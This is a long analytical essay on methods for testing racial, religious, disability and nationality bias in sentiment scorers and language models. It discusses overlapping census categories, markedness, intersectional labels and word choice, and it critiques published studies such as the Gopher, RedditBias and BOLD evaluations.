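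In the audit of *The Pile* (2021), some sentences contain both "black man" and "white woman", so they count toward both groups' averages and can distort the gap between them. The reported gap in average sentiment between Black and white people was 0.034. If a quarter of the sentences in each sample had named both groups, the true gap would have been about 0.045. The real shares are unknown and probably unequal, so the true gap could also be smaller than 0.034.

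The simplest solution is to remove the sentences that name both groups and report their results separately. This leaves fewer sentences but requires no assumptions about *p*. It doesn't help when a person belongs to two groups but the sentence names only one, as when a review calls a Black Cuban waiter "Cuban".

### What templates solve and what they leave unclear

Templates avoid double counting because each sentence has one slot and so names only one group. But the tester still doesn't know which people the label refers to. "The main character was Hispanic" and "The main character was white" can both be true of the same character, so a swap meant to change the group may only change which fact about the character the sentence mentions.

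When one group is part of another, a formula similar to the one for real text applies. Suppose a scorer would rate a sentence 0.40 if it were clearly about Indians and 0.60 if it were clearly about other Asians. If the scorer treats "Asian" as a mixture of one quarter Indians and three quarters other Asians, it will rate the "Asian" sentence 0.55. The gap between "Asian" and "Indian" is then 0.15, although the scorer rates Indians 0.20 below other Asians. Testers can count the shared sentences in real text, but nobody can count the proportions in a scorer's mixture, which may vary with the training text.

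More specific labels overlap less. Very few people fit both "Indian" and "Korean", or both "South Asian" and "East Asian", although the boundaries are still unclear. The typical words for "East Asian" in the 2021 study included "Thai", "Vietnamese" and "Indonesian", though all three countries are in Southeast Asia.

### Official categories

Official statistics seem a natural source of well-defined groups, and Field and colleagues found that the US census was the source researchers gave most often for their racial categories. But these categories have changed over time. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets them, and the Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026) traces three versions:

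| Year | Racial categories | Hispanic or Latino | Middle Eastern or North African |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | American Indian or Alaskan Native; Asian or Pacific Islander; Black; White | separate ethnicity | counted as White |
| 1997 | as before, but Asian and Pacific Islander are separate | separate ethnicity | counted as White |
| 2024 | one list for race and ethnicity, with seven categories | one of the seven | one of the seven |

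The 1977 version assigned people of mixed background to the category that best matched how their community saw them. Since 1997, the preferred method has been to ask people how they identify.

Many Latinos did not see themselves in any of the races on the old form and chose "Some other race", as did many people from Middle Eastern and North African families. OMB (2024) therefore merged the questions on race and ethnicity and let people choose as many categories as they like. Some researchers objected that a merged question could blur the difference between race and ethnicity and hide Afro-Latinos in the statistics, according to Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026).

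The 2024 standards are still in force at the end of 2026, but the government has slowed their introduction. OMB (2026) gave agencies until March 2027 to submit their plans, and they have until September 2029 to change their forms. Some have already changed them. The Census Bureau had planned to use the new question in the 2027 American Community Survey, its largest survey, but announced in May that it would keep the 1997 categories, as Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026) reports.

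In September, the Census Bureau (2026) went further and proposed restricting demographic questions on the census itself, arguing that the count should be "colorblind". Under the proposal, the 2030 census would not ask about race or ethnicity. The bureau could still ask in other surveys or take the information from government records, according to *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline* (Contreras, 2026). Critics say that using records would give the government more power to decide people's race for them. It was still a proposal on 9 November, when the Office of Senator Angus King (2026) published a letter from 26 senators asking the bureau to withdraw it.

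The phrase "the official US categories" is no longer precise. A Lebanese American counts as white in a survey that follows the 1997 version and as Middle Eastern or North African in one that follows the 2024 version. Testers who borrow official categories should give the year of the version they used.

The groups overlap even in the newest version, because anyone can choose several. In 2020, 33.8 million Americans, or 10.2%, reported two or more races, up from 9 million, or 2.9%, in 2010. Contreras notes that much of the increase came from changes in how the bureau asked the question and processed the answers. The amount of overlap therefore depends partly on the form.

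The standards also don't cover religion, and OMB describes the categories in *The 2024 Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* as "socio-political constructs". The categories are meant to make data from different agencies comparable, not to supply words for test sentences. A customer might write "Hawaiian" in a review but is unlikely to write "Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander".

### Should the categories be separate?

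Results are easier to interpret when categories don't overlap. If nobody belongs to both groups, each text counts once, and a gap means that the scorer treats some people differently from others. Standard statistical tests for comparing samples also assume that no text appears in both. A developer repairing the scorer can learn more about where to look from a gap between "Korean" and "Indian" than from a gap between "Asian" and "Indian".

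Field and colleagues argue against treating such categories as facts about people. They distinguish the race a person identifies with, the race other people see, and the race a person believes others see. These can differ, so a test has no correct label to rely on. For example, the census long treated "Hispanic" as an ethnicity only, but surveys suggest that about two thirds of Hispanic people consider it part of their racial background. On this view, a list with overlapping categories describes how people identify more accurately than a list without them.

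They also object to researchers who reuse US census categories without asking who defined them and why, because this makes historical divisions look natural and applies them to countries where they don't fit. India, where caste and region matter more, is one example.

A list can also have little overlap because it leaves people out. Field and colleagues counted 47 sets of racial categories in the papers they reviewed, and 20 of them included only Black and white people. A test that uses such a list can't detect a problem with any other group.

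The two positions are easier to reconcile in a bias test than in a census, because a census has to categorize everyone, while a tester only has to choose which labels to compare. The labels within one comparison should share as few members as possible. Otherwise, the size of the difference between their sentiment scores has no clear meaning. But the full set of labels doesn't have to put each person in exactly one group. A tester can compare "Korean" with "Indian" in one test and "Muslim" with "Hindu" in another, even though the same person could appear in both. People who belong to two groups in the same comparison need labels of their own.

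### Combined labels

Testing one attribute at a time can miss bias against people who belong to several groups. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term *intersectionality* in 1989 for the idea that discrimination against Black women, for example, isn't simply racism plus sexism. Research on racism tends to focus on Black men, and research on sexism on white women. Field and colleagues found that almost all the work they reviewed considered a single attribute. The few exceptions studied word embeddings or which words appear together, and none studied sentiment analysis. The names in the Equity Evaluation Corpus combine race and gender, but the corpus was used mainly to compare one attribute at a time.

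Suppose a tester wants to know how a scorer treats a "Black Muslim woman". A low score for the phrase isn't enough, since it may only add up the effects of "Black" and "Muslim". The tester needs four versions of each sentence (these scores are invented):

| Label | Average score |
|---|---|
| woman | 0.52 |
| Black woman | 0.48 |
| Muslim woman | 0.47 |
| Black Muslim woman | 0.35 |

On its own, "Black" lowers the score by 0.04 and "Muslim" lowers it by 0.05. If the effects added up, the combined label would score 0.52 − 0.04 − 0.05 = 0.43. The actual score is 0.08 lower, and no test of single labels would have found that difference. To see whether the difference is specific to women, the tester has to repeat all four versions with "man", for a total of eight versions.

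The extra effect is harder to measure than a gap between two groups because it combines four averages instead of two. If the averages have independent errors, each with a standard error of 0.01, the extra effect has a standard error of 0.02, compared with 0.014 for the gap. An effect of 0.08 would be clearly distinguishable from zero, but one of 0.03 would not.

The number of combinations also grows quickly. Seven racial groups, ten religions and two genders give 140 combined labels. If a tester checks each one for an extra effect at the usual 5% level, about seven will look significant by chance. It is better to choose a few combinations in advance, preferably ones that appear in the company's own texts.

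The score for a longer label such as "Black Muslim woman" may differ from the score for "woman" because the phrase is longer or less common. A tester can check this by adding words that should be neutral, as in "tall left-handed woman". If that phrase also scores lower than expected from its parts, the low score for the combined identity label is poor evidence of bias.

A combination of identity terms can also have a meaning that its parts lack. In the United States, "Black Muslims" was for decades a common name for members of the Nation of Islam, a Black nationalist religious movement. A scorer trained on older news reports may therefore associate the phrase with political controversy. "A Muslim woman from Senegal" avoids that meaning but adds a nationality and leaves her race unstated.

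Existing word lists offer little help. The list from Mun and colleagues has 19 entries for combined identities, such as "black women" and "queer men of color", but none includes a religion or a nationality. A search for single words would count a post about a Black Muslim woman once under race and once under religion, and the tester would have to read the post to learn that both words describe the same person.

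## Naming a group that is usually left unnamed

Writers use "a Black woman" and "a white woman" differently, even though the phrases have the same length and grammar and so look like an ideal counterfactual pair. American newspapers often called Barack Obama the first "Black president" but had little reason to call George W. Bush a "white president", because "president" alone was enough. When "white president" does appear in print, race is usually already the subject, as in an article that compares Obama with his predecessors.

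Writers name a group when it departs from the assumed default and leave the default unnamed, a habit called *markedness*. The idea comes from the study of grammar. According to *Marked Personas* (2023), the linguist Linda Waugh applied it to gender and race in 1982, noting that men tend to be the default gender and that US texts usually mention white people without giving their race. Writers often call a woman who runs a company a "female CEO" but call a man in the same job a "CEO". They also seldom say "heterosexual", and some German pronouns default to a masculine form.

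An unmarked group's label is not only rare but also comes from unusual kinds of text. Let *r* be the share of texts about a group's members in which race is the subject, and assume that these texts always name the race. Let *m* be the share of all other texts that name it anyway. Then:

share of labelled mentions that come from texts about race = *r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*) × *m*)

Suppose race is the subject of 5% of texts about Black managers, and writers mention it in 10% of the rest. About 34% of the mentions of a "Black manager" then come from texts about race. For white managers, suppose race is the subject of only 2% of texts, but writers mention it in just 0.5% of the rest. About 80% of the mentions of a "white manager" then come from texts about race. In a language model's training data drawn from these texts, "white manager" will appear mostly in arguments about discrimination or privilege,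 even though few texts about white managers are about race.

There is some direct evidence that models learn this habit. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) tested CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. In three sets of pictures, CLIP matched 33%, 51% and 54% of white faces more closely with "a photo of a person" than with "a photo of a white person". It did so much less often for Black and Asian faces.

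### False positive rates by race

Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026), in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, measured what happens when test sentences name white people anyway. This is the final version of their paper on unstated norms, which Kohankhaki and colleagues first posted in April 2024 and have since extended and retitled. They compared the same six racial groups as Czarnowska and colleagues on three sets of templates:

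| Template set | Origin | Example | Correct classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Czarnowska and colleagues | It was a splendid show of {X} heritage. | a third each |
| Regard | Sheng and colleagues, first half of each sentence | {X person} was a pimp. | all three |
| NS-Prompts | job descriptions from Wikipedia | A {X} cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons or comics. | neutral only |

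They trained eleven models five times each to classify sentiment, using about 12,000 labelled sentences. They also prompted six models that had no special training to classify the Amazon sentences. Some prompts contained only the question, some added nine solved examples, and some asked the model to reason first.

For each group, they calculated the negative-sentiment false positive rate and a matching rate for texts wrongly labeled positive, and compared both with the average over the six groups. If a group has more wrong "negative" labels and fewer wrong "positive" labels than average, its scores are too low.

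White people are a group usually left unnamed. On the Amazon sentences, most of the trained models wrongly labeled texts about white people negative significantly more often than average, and all of them wrongly labeled such texts positive less often than average. Some models also wrongly labeled texts about African Americans and Asians negative more often, but the increase was smaller. On the job descriptions, RoBERTa and Llama-2 labeled too many of the sentences about white people negative, while the other models were close to average, but all the models labeled fewer of these sentences positive. The Regard sentences gave similar but somewhat smaller gaps.

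The prompted models had the same pattern for white people and African Americans in most settings, though with more uncertainty. Kohankhaki and colleagues conclude that the pattern comes from the models' original training, not the later training on sentiment. This is reasonable because prompting skips the later training.

They also calculated a *gap span* for each trained model, the largest difference in an error rate between any two groups, averaged over the three template sets. The last column below gives accuracy on the Amazon sentences.

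| Model | Span, wrongly "negative" | Span, wrongly "positive" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 0.207 | 0.143 | 65% |
| RoBERTa-355M | 0.198 | 0.154 | 62% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.144 | 0.133 | 51% |
| RoBERTa-125M | 0.126 | 0.152 | 64% |
| OPT-350M | 0.118 | 0.132 | 69% |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.104 | 0.128 | 74% |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.081 | 0.089 | 74% |
| OPT-13B | 0.056 | 0.144 | not given |
| OPT-125M | 0.039 | 0.136 | 69% |
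| Mistral-7B | 0.032 | 0.141 | 74% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.020 | 0.089 | 82% |

A span of 0.207 means that the error rates of the highest and lowest groups differed by about 21 percentage points, which is not the gap for white people specifically. The white group was at one end of the span in 58% of cases for wrong "negative" labels and in every case for wrong "positive" ones. With six groups, chance would put a given group at an end a third of the time. The most consistent result is therefore that scorers seldom give white people a wrong "positive" label, while the extra "negative" labels are less consistent.

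The drop from 0.207 to 0.020 suggests that newer models have less of a problem, as Kohankhaki and colleagues cautiously conclude, but Llama-3's small span may simply reflect a better classifier. A model that makes fewer mistakes has less room for differences between groups, and across the ten models with both figures, accuracy and the "negative" span have a correlation of about −0.69. OPT-125M, an old and very small model, also has a span of only 0.039, and Llama-3 does no better than OPT-6.7B on wrong "positive" labels.

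The choice of words is another weakness. The published sentence counts imply one adjective each for white and Asian people, two each for African American, Hispanic and Pacific Islander people, and three for American Indians. The result for white people therefore seems to depend on a single word. Only 40 of the 60 Amazon templates are positive or neutral, so one sentence can move this group's "negative" error rate by 2.5 percentage points. The uncertainty ranges don't account for this because they come from repeated runs on the same sentences. Adding "Caucasian" or "European American" would help show whether the result concerns white people or the word "white".

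### What Gopher wrote about each group

Researchers at DeepMind noticed something similar in 2021 when they tested their language model Gopher. They measured the sentiment of text Gopher generated, so their results reflect the contexts it had learned for each label more than how a scorer treats the label.

"Scaling Language Models: Methods, Analysis & Insights from Training Gopher" used 34 openings to test for race and religion bias, such as "The {X} person couldn't" and "Our neighbor, the {X} lady, frequently". The six race labels came from OpenAI's test of GPT-3, and the religious labels were Atheist, Buddhist, Christian, Hindu, Muslim and Jewish. Both tests also included a version with no label, which the paper attributes to markedness, the tendency to leave a default group unnamed. Gopher generated 100 continuations of each opening, or 3,400 texts per label. Google's sentiment service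 scored only the continuations, which reduced the label's effect on the scores.

"White" and "Black" both had notably low average scores. The version with no label had a slightly positive average. The researchers then looked for words that appeared more often with one label than with another. These are some of the nouns they found:

| Comparison | More common with the first | More common with the second |
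|---|---|---|
| Black and White | hair, police, community, music, beauty | racist, race, privilege, racism |
| Black and no label | hair, police, skin, racism, race | life, car, time |
| White and no label | racist, race, color, skin | life, time, car, home |

Adding "white" or "Black" to a prompt made Gopher write more about race. The effect was stronger for "white", while "Black" also led to text about hair, music and community. DeepMind's researchers attribute the stronger effect to markedness. They argue that because white is the assumed default, writers mention it mostly when race and racism are relevant. They advise against swapping group terms without careful thought about markedness and which groups to compare.

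The word lists fit this explanation well, but they are based on differences in counts that were not tested for significance. "Encounter" is also typical of the texts with no label, probably because one of the openings contains it.

The religion results fit this pattern less well. Christianity is the usual default in American text, but "Atheist" had the notably low score. Christians often name their own religion, in phrases such as "Christian music" and "Christian school", so "Christian" may have many more everyday uses than "white". If so, a tester can't assume that every majority group has a label that writers avoid.

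The country test had 30 openings and no version without a label. Five of its ten countries were Syria, Iran, Iraq, Libya and Pakistan, and the other five were Denmark, Iceland, Finland, Italy and Chile. Syria led to verbs such as "flee", "escape" and "help", while Iceland led to "visit", "see" and "eat". This difference has more to do with war than with markedness, and a list with fewer countries in crisis would probably have produced a smaller gap. The researchers warn that forcing equal sentiment for all countries could erase historical and political context.

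### Four possible explanations

Kohankhaki and colleagues offer markedness as a hypothesis, which they did not test directly. They think naming white people makes a sentence unlike a model's training text, which leads to more errors. Unfamiliar wording alone does not fully explain their results. It should cause mistakes in both directions, but texts about white people received too many "negative" labels and too few "positive" ones. "Pacific Islander cartoonist" is also surely at least as rare as "white cartoonist", yet white people were the group that stood out. A scorer might treat unfamiliar text as slightly negative, but then texts about Pacific Islanders should score low too.

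Two further tests with prompted models give the best support for markedness. "Heterosexual" showed the same pattern as "white", with more wrong "negative" labels and fewer wrong "positive" ones. Terms for men did too, although fewer of the differences were significant. Writers usually leave all three groups unnamed.

The colour meaning of "white" is a poor explanation for the lower scores. The colour has mostly favourable associations in English, so a scorer that read the word that way should give higher scores. The colour meaning also doesn't explain the result for "heterosexual". However, the tests of "black" and "white" in Llama 3 show that a model can treat the words as colours when the text is ambiguous, so this meaning may still weaken or distort the result.

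Text about racism is a better candidate. Words such as "racist" and "racism" occur near both "Black" and "white", which could explain why Kohankhaki and colleagues found similar patterns for white people and African Americans. But in *The Pile*, the words near phrases such as "white woman" were less negative than those near "black man", so if this explanation were right, Black people should get the lowest scores.

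Texts about racism don't always portray white people negatively, either. *Mind vs. Mouth* (2023) gives examples in which ChatGPT completed a sentence comparing a white American with a Black American. It described the white person as "privileged", "respected" and "secure", and the Black person as "marginalized", "mistreated" and "vulnerable". A scorer trained on such sentences might link "white" with good fortune. Because ChatGPT was prompted to contrast the two people, these examples don't show how often such wording appears in ordinary text.

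This explanation also overlaps with markedness. Texts about racism make up a large share of the uses of "white" partly because writers on other subjects leave the word out. The two explanations differ in whether the low score comes from the strangeness of the phrase (markedness) or from the subjects it appears with.

Finally, the models might really treat white people worse. Kohankhaki and colleagues doubt this but have not ruled it out. One possible cause is training meant to protect minorities, which could overcorrect. Nearly all the models they used were base models without such training, so it can't explain most of their results, but it may matter in other systems. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a test in which GPT-4 favoured Black and Hispanic job candidates for several medical specialties when their résumés stated their race. The preference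 was much weaker when only a surname indicated race. That difference is consistent with either a real preference or an effect of unusual wording, since both could depend on an explicit label.

More recent results point the other way. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) compares ratings linked to news headlines for GPT, Llama, Claude and Nemotron models. On headlines unrelated to race, ratings were significantly less positive in the Black condition than in the white one in 80 of 92 comparisons. The average difference was 0.15 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 2. The pattern was weakest for Claude, where 11 of 20 comparisons were significant. The task differs from scoring template sentences, so these results don't contradict the earlier ones, but they make a general tendency to treat white people worse less likely. They also show that racial differences can appear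 even when the text isn't about race.

### How to tell them apart

Kohankhaki and colleagues say that a proper test would mean training a language model from scratch on text that names every group equally consistently, then running the same templates. That would be very expensive. Three smaller tests could already separate the explanations, because each explanation predicts a different set of results:

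| Explanation | "White jacket" scores below "black jacket" | "Right-handed manager" scores below "left-handed manager" | Typically white first names score below others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar wording | no | yes | no |
| Colour meaning | yes | no | no |
| Text about racism | no | no | no |
| Real difference in treatment | no | no | yes |

Handedness is a useful test because right-handed people are a majority that writers rarely name, and handedness has no history comparable to racism. A low sentiment score for "right-handed manager" would therefore suggest that naming a group that usually goes unnamed is enough to lower the score. Personal names are a weaker test because they signal more than race.

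More than one explanation may be correct, so the answers could be mixed. Even three "no" answers would be only indirect evidence that texts about racism lower the score for "white". Researchers could test this by training two small models on the same material, but removing texts about racism for one of them. If those texts are the cause, "white" should score higher in the model trained without them.

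An even easier check is possible with an open model, whose internal probabilities are accessible. The tester can measure the probability the model assigns to each label in each template. If unfamiliar wording is the cause, scores should fall most where the label is least probable, whichever group it names.

### Comparing with no label at all

Kohankhaki and colleagues suggest scoring each sentence with and without the label, as in "a white CEO" and "a CEO", with the unlabeled version as the no-attribute baseline. The main advantage is that people actually write "a CEO", so at least one of the two sentences is natural.

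A simple model shows what the baseline can add:

score with a label = score without it + effect of mentioning race + effect of the group

If the effect of mentioning race were the same for everyone, it would disappear when the tester subtracted one group's score from another's. Markedness means that it may not be the same. In this invented example, the scorer has a real bias of −0.05 against Black people and none against white people, but reacts more strongly to the unusual mention of "white":

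| Text | Effect of mentioning race | Effect of the group | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A manager called me back. | – | – | 0.55 |
| A Black manager called me back. | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.48 |
| A white manager called me back. | −0.06 | 0.00 | 0.49 |

Swapping one label for the other changes the score by only 0.01, which hides most of the bias. An artificially low score for "white" can therefore make a scorer look fairer to Black people than it is. Comparison with the baseline shows that both labels lower the score, by 0.07 and 0.06, but not how much of each drop comes from mentioning any group at all and how much from the particular group mentioned.

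A sentence with a group label is also longer and more specific than the baseline. Testers can estimate the effect of this difference by adding a version with a neutral word, such as "a local manager". If adding "local" lowers the score by 0.02, this effect is enough to explain a drop of the same size after adding a group label.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show in *Compared to What?* how much such a control can matter. The model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases when they changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and in 14.1% when they only reworded a sentence without changing its meaning. They therefore recommend comparing each swap with a rewording that changes a similar share of the text. When they applied this method to an earlier study of medical decisions, only 5 of 120 tests still showed a significant effect. They still found a small but clear gender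 effect when they used it on a test that matched biographies with occupations.

This control matters most when testers count changed labels, because random changes up and down mostly cancel out in an average score gap. Random changes also can't explain why so many models in the study by Kohankhaki and colleagues erred in the same direction.

Another difficulty is that models can associate text with a group even when the text doesn't name one. *Marked Attribute Bias in Natural Language Inference* (2021) describes models that tend to infer "He prepared a meal" from "A person prepared a meal", but not "She prepared a meal". *Unmasking Implicit Bias* (2025) compares language models' answers with and without a description of the people involved. Answers without a description were most similar to those for people described as middle-aged, abled, native-born or Caucasian, among other traits.

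If the scorer treats an unnamed manager as probably white, the baseline score for "a manager" partly reflects the score for "a white manager". Suppose it treats "a manager" as 80% white and 20% Black, and that mentioning race has no effect of its own. The difference between the scores for "a Black manager" and "a manager" will then be only 80% of the true difference between the groups. The difference between "a white manager" and "a manager" will be the other 20%, with the opposite sign. Nobody knows the real proportions, and they may vary by job.

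Some templates, such as "The main character was {X}" and "What a sad day to be {X}", are incomplete without a label. DeepMind's list included "This {X} owned business" and "Just because you're {X} doesn't mean", which become "This owned business" and "Just because you're doesn't mean". Odd openings like these may have affected the average for Gopher's texts with no label. A tester who wants a baseline should put the label before a noun and check that every sentence still makes sense without it.

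Rewriting the sentence to avoid this can introduce other differences that affect the score. The control questions in *From Minds to Models* named no race, but they also differed from the other questions in other ways, such as asking where the person or custom came from. Answers from the three GPT models had an average sentiment of 0.35 for the control, 0.45 for "African American" and 0.60 for "European", on a scale from −1 to 1. Naming a mostly white group therefore went with a higher score than naming no group. But no pair of groups differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons, and the change in wording could explain part of the difference. "European" is also a different label from "white", with everyday uses in travel, food and football.

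The most useful comparison depends on the texts the company has to score. Customers may write "the manager" or "the Black manager", but few will write "the white manager". If the first two versions get different scores, some customers' reviews will count differently, whatever the cause. Comparing them measures the effect of mentioning that someone is Black. To find out whether the scorer treats Black and white people differently, testers also need a version with "white", one with a neutral word, and preferably one that indicates race without a label.

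## Different words for the same group

A tester can often describe the same group in different words. A man can be "gay" or "homosexual", "epileptic" or "a person with epilepsy", "an Iranian" or "a man from Iran". If the scorer rates these terms differently, part of the score gap between two groups comes from the choice of words. The size of that error depends on how much the scores vary among terms for one group and on how many of those terms the tester uses.

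### Register and grammar

Some synonyms differ in register, meaning how formal they are and where people use them. "Gay" is the everyday word. "Homosexual" is more common in medical, legal and religious writing, including older texts that treat homosexuality as an illness or a sin. A tester who compares "homosexual" with "straight" may therefore mistake a reaction to clinical language for a reaction to gay people. "Homosexual" and "heterosexual" are closer in register. *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* showed in pilot tests that such differences don't always matter.

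Grammar causes a similar problem. "A Muslim" and "a Swede" are ordinary English, but "a Black" and "a gay" are offensive to many people, and "a deaf" isn't English. A template such as "I talked to a {X}" is neutral for some groups and insulting for others. Adding "person" to every label removes the insult, but people seldom write "a Christian person". No single form is equally natural for all groups, so it makes sense to test two forms and report both sets of results.

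### Mismatched pairs in RedditBias

Even published lists compare words that differ in more than the group they name. In *REDDITBIAS*, Barikeri, Lauscher and colleagues (2021) collected Reddit comments that express stereotypes about minorities and swapped the minority's label for the majority's. For example, "everyone knows jews are greedy" became a claim about Christians. They compared the two versions' *perplexity*, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability, and counted lower perplexity for the original comments as bias.

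These are some of the pairs they used for the swaps:

| Groups compared | Pair | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Muslims and Christians | arabs – americans | an ethnic group becomes a nationality |
| Muslims and Christians | islamism – christianity | a political ideology becomes a religion |
| Muslims and Christians | islamic – christian | "Islamic" mostly describes things, "Christian" also describes people |
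| Black and white people | negroes – caucasians | a dated, offensive word becomes a formal one |
| LGBTQ and straight people | gays – straight | a noun becomes an adjective |
| LGBTQ and straight people | bisexuals – monosexuals | a common word becomes a very rare one |

Three of the five pairs for Muslims have this kind of fault, but none of the four for Jews do ("judaism" and "christianity", for instance, match well), so the comparison for Muslims is less reliable than the one for Jews.

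Some of the faults skew the result in a predictable direction. Many of the comments contain "gays are", which the swap turns into the ungrammatical "straight are". A language model will assign that a low probability whatever it has learned about gay people, so the original comment looks more probable and the tester finds bias. "Monosexuals" has the same effect because it is so rare. In a sentiment test, "islamism" would be the bigger worry. Most texts that use the word are about extremism, so a scorer could easily give it a low score, which the tester would record as bias against Muslims.

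Barikeri and colleagues found significant bias in DialoGPT, an early conversational model, on two of their five comparisons. They knew that longer lists of terms would be harder to keep clean, and mostly chose shorter ones.

### Recommended and discouraged phrases for disability

Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020), in *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities*, measured how much wording changes a sentiment score. They used 56 phrases for disabled people, of which guidelines from three US organisations recommend 22 and discourage 34, and two phrases for people without a disability. They took 1,000 Reddit sentences containing "he" or "she", replaced a pronoun with each phrase, and recorded the change in Google's sentiment score, which runs from −1 to 1.

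| Category | Recommended phrases | Discouraged phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebral palsy | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| Chronic illness | −0.09 | −0.27 |
| Cognitive | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Down's syndrome | −0.14 | −0.01 |
| Epilepsy | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Hearing | −0.02 | −0.09 |
| Mental health | −0.03 | −0.15 |
| Mobility | −0.11 | −0.03 |
| Physical | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Short stature | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Sight | −0.02 | −0.03 |
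| Unspecified disability | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| *No disability* | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| *Overall* | −0.04 | −0.06 |

Overall, the discouraged phrases lowered the score slightly more, but they did so in only six of the twelve disability categories. The recommended phrases lowered it more in four, and there was no difference in two. The largest drop, −0.27, comes from a single phrase, "an invalid", which is spelled the same as the word for "not valid". For Down's syndrome, the recommended phrase lowered the score by 0.14 and an old slur by only 0.01, so sentiment scores are no guide to which words are acceptable. One possible reason is that the scorer had learned to treat "syndrome" as negative, while the slur was rare in its training data.

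The guidelines mostly favour *person-first* wording ("a person with epilepsy") over *identity-first* wording ("an epileptic person"). Epilepsy offers the cleanest comparison because it has one phrase of each kind, and both lowered the score by 0.03. For cerebral palsy, the person-first phrase scored lower. The overall averages don't show the effect of this choice alone, because the recommended list also includes "a deaf person" and "a wheelchair user", and the discouraged list includes many insults. Many Deaf and autistic people prefer identity-first wording. Hutchinson and colleagues note that they followed US norms.

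The table is weaker evidence of bias against disabled people than it may seem. "A person without a disability" lowered the score by 0.05, a larger drop than the recommended phrases caused in seven of the twelve categories. Apparently, either replacing "she" with a long phrase lowers the score, or the word "disability" lowers it even after "without". Some swaps also break the grammar, since "the deaf" is plural and "she" is not. *Identification of Bias Against People with Disabilities in Sentiment Analysis* (2021) reports a clearer result from 1,126 sentences written to test for this bias. Four widely used tools, including Google's, showed strong negative bias when a sentence mentioned disability.

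A further experiment suggests that the low score for Down's syndrome comes from the phrase itself. Hutchinson and colleagues had BERT complete sentences such as "A person with Down's syndrome is …", then scored its ten most probable words in the sentence "A person is …", without the original phrase. Only 9% of the words for Down's syndrome gave a negative score, the lowest share of any category, compared with 18% for people without a disability and 35% for the mobility category.

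### A country or its people

For nationality, a tester can use the name of the country or a word for its people. News reports often use "Iran" to mean the government, as in "Iran rejected the proposal", and many of these reports are about sanctions or war. "Iranians" is more likely to appear in text about how people live. The low scores for Middle Eastern countries in the Gopher test are therefore weak evidence of how the model writes about people from those countries.

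Sweeney and Najafian (2019), in *A Transparent Framework for Evaluating Unintended Demographic Bias in Word Embeddings*, used words for people of different nationalities, such as "Mexican" and "Scottish", some of which also name languages. They chose the terms most frequent in Wikipedia. They then trained a simple classifier to tell positive words from negative ones by their embeddings, and used it to estimate the probability that each nationality word was negative.

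To summarise the result, they divided each probability by the sum over all the terms, which gives shares *p*₁ to *p*ₜ that add up to 1. Their measure is the distance of these shares from a perfectly even split:

bias = *p*₁ × ln(*t* × *p*₁) + … + *p*ₜ × ln(*t* × *p*ₜ)

If three nationalities have probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, the shares are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 and the bias is about 0.06. With equal probabilities, it is zero. The published results cover three sets of embeddings:

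| Terms | GloVe | Word2Vec | ConceptNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| National origin | 0.6225 | 0.1945 | 0.0102 |
| Religion | 0.3692 | 0.1026 | 0.0291 |

So the same nationality words look about 60 times as biased in GloVe as in ConceptNet, which combines other embeddings with curated sources. But the measure ignores how negative the words are overall. Probabilities of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.02 also give 0.06, although a scorer would hardly ever treat any of these words as negative. The measure's maximum also rises with the number of terms, so the rows for national origin and religion aren't directly comparable.

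Choosing words by frequency prevents a tester from picking the terms that give the most striking result. However, the most frequent word in Wikipedia may not be the one customers use, and "Mexican" in an encyclopedia often describes a state, a war or a film. With only one word per nationality, the test also can't separate a reaction to Mexicans from a reaction to the word "Mexican". Running it again with "Mexico" and "Mexicans" would show how much the form of the word matters.

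### A faith or its followers

A text can criticise the doctrine of Islam without being hostile to Muslims. This distinction between a religion and its believers affects the results from *BOLD* (Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues, 2021), a widely used set of 23,679 prompts for language models to continue. The prompts are the openings of real Wikipedia sentences, such as "As a religion, Islam emphasizes the". The set includes 639 prompts about six religions and atheism, and the published examples name the belief rather than the believers.

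Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, ran these prompts on eleven open models from the Mistral, Llama and Qwen families, with ten continuations per prompt. Texts about atheism had lower average sentiment than texts about Christianity in all eleven models, by 0.04 to 0.24, and the difference was significant in ten. Texts about Islam had average sentiment within 0.03 of texts about Christianity in every model, and none of these differences was significant.

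The results don't establish that these models are biased against atheists, because the prompts are not counterfactual pairs. The sentences for each belief come from articles on different subjects. An article on Christianity may cover charity, music and architecture, while one on atheism has to cover what atheists reject, who criticised them and where the law punished them. Words such as "reject", "absence" and "denial" can lower a sentiment score even in a fair and friendly text.

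Several results fit this explanation. Continuations about atheism were less often toxic than those about Christianity in all eleven models, which is hard to explain by hostility. The results for jobs show how large a gap subject matter can produce. Texts about corporate titles scored 0.09 to 0.22 higher than texts about branches of engineering, with an average difference of about 0.15. Few people would call that difference a prejudice, yet it is about the same as the average gap between Christianity and atheism.

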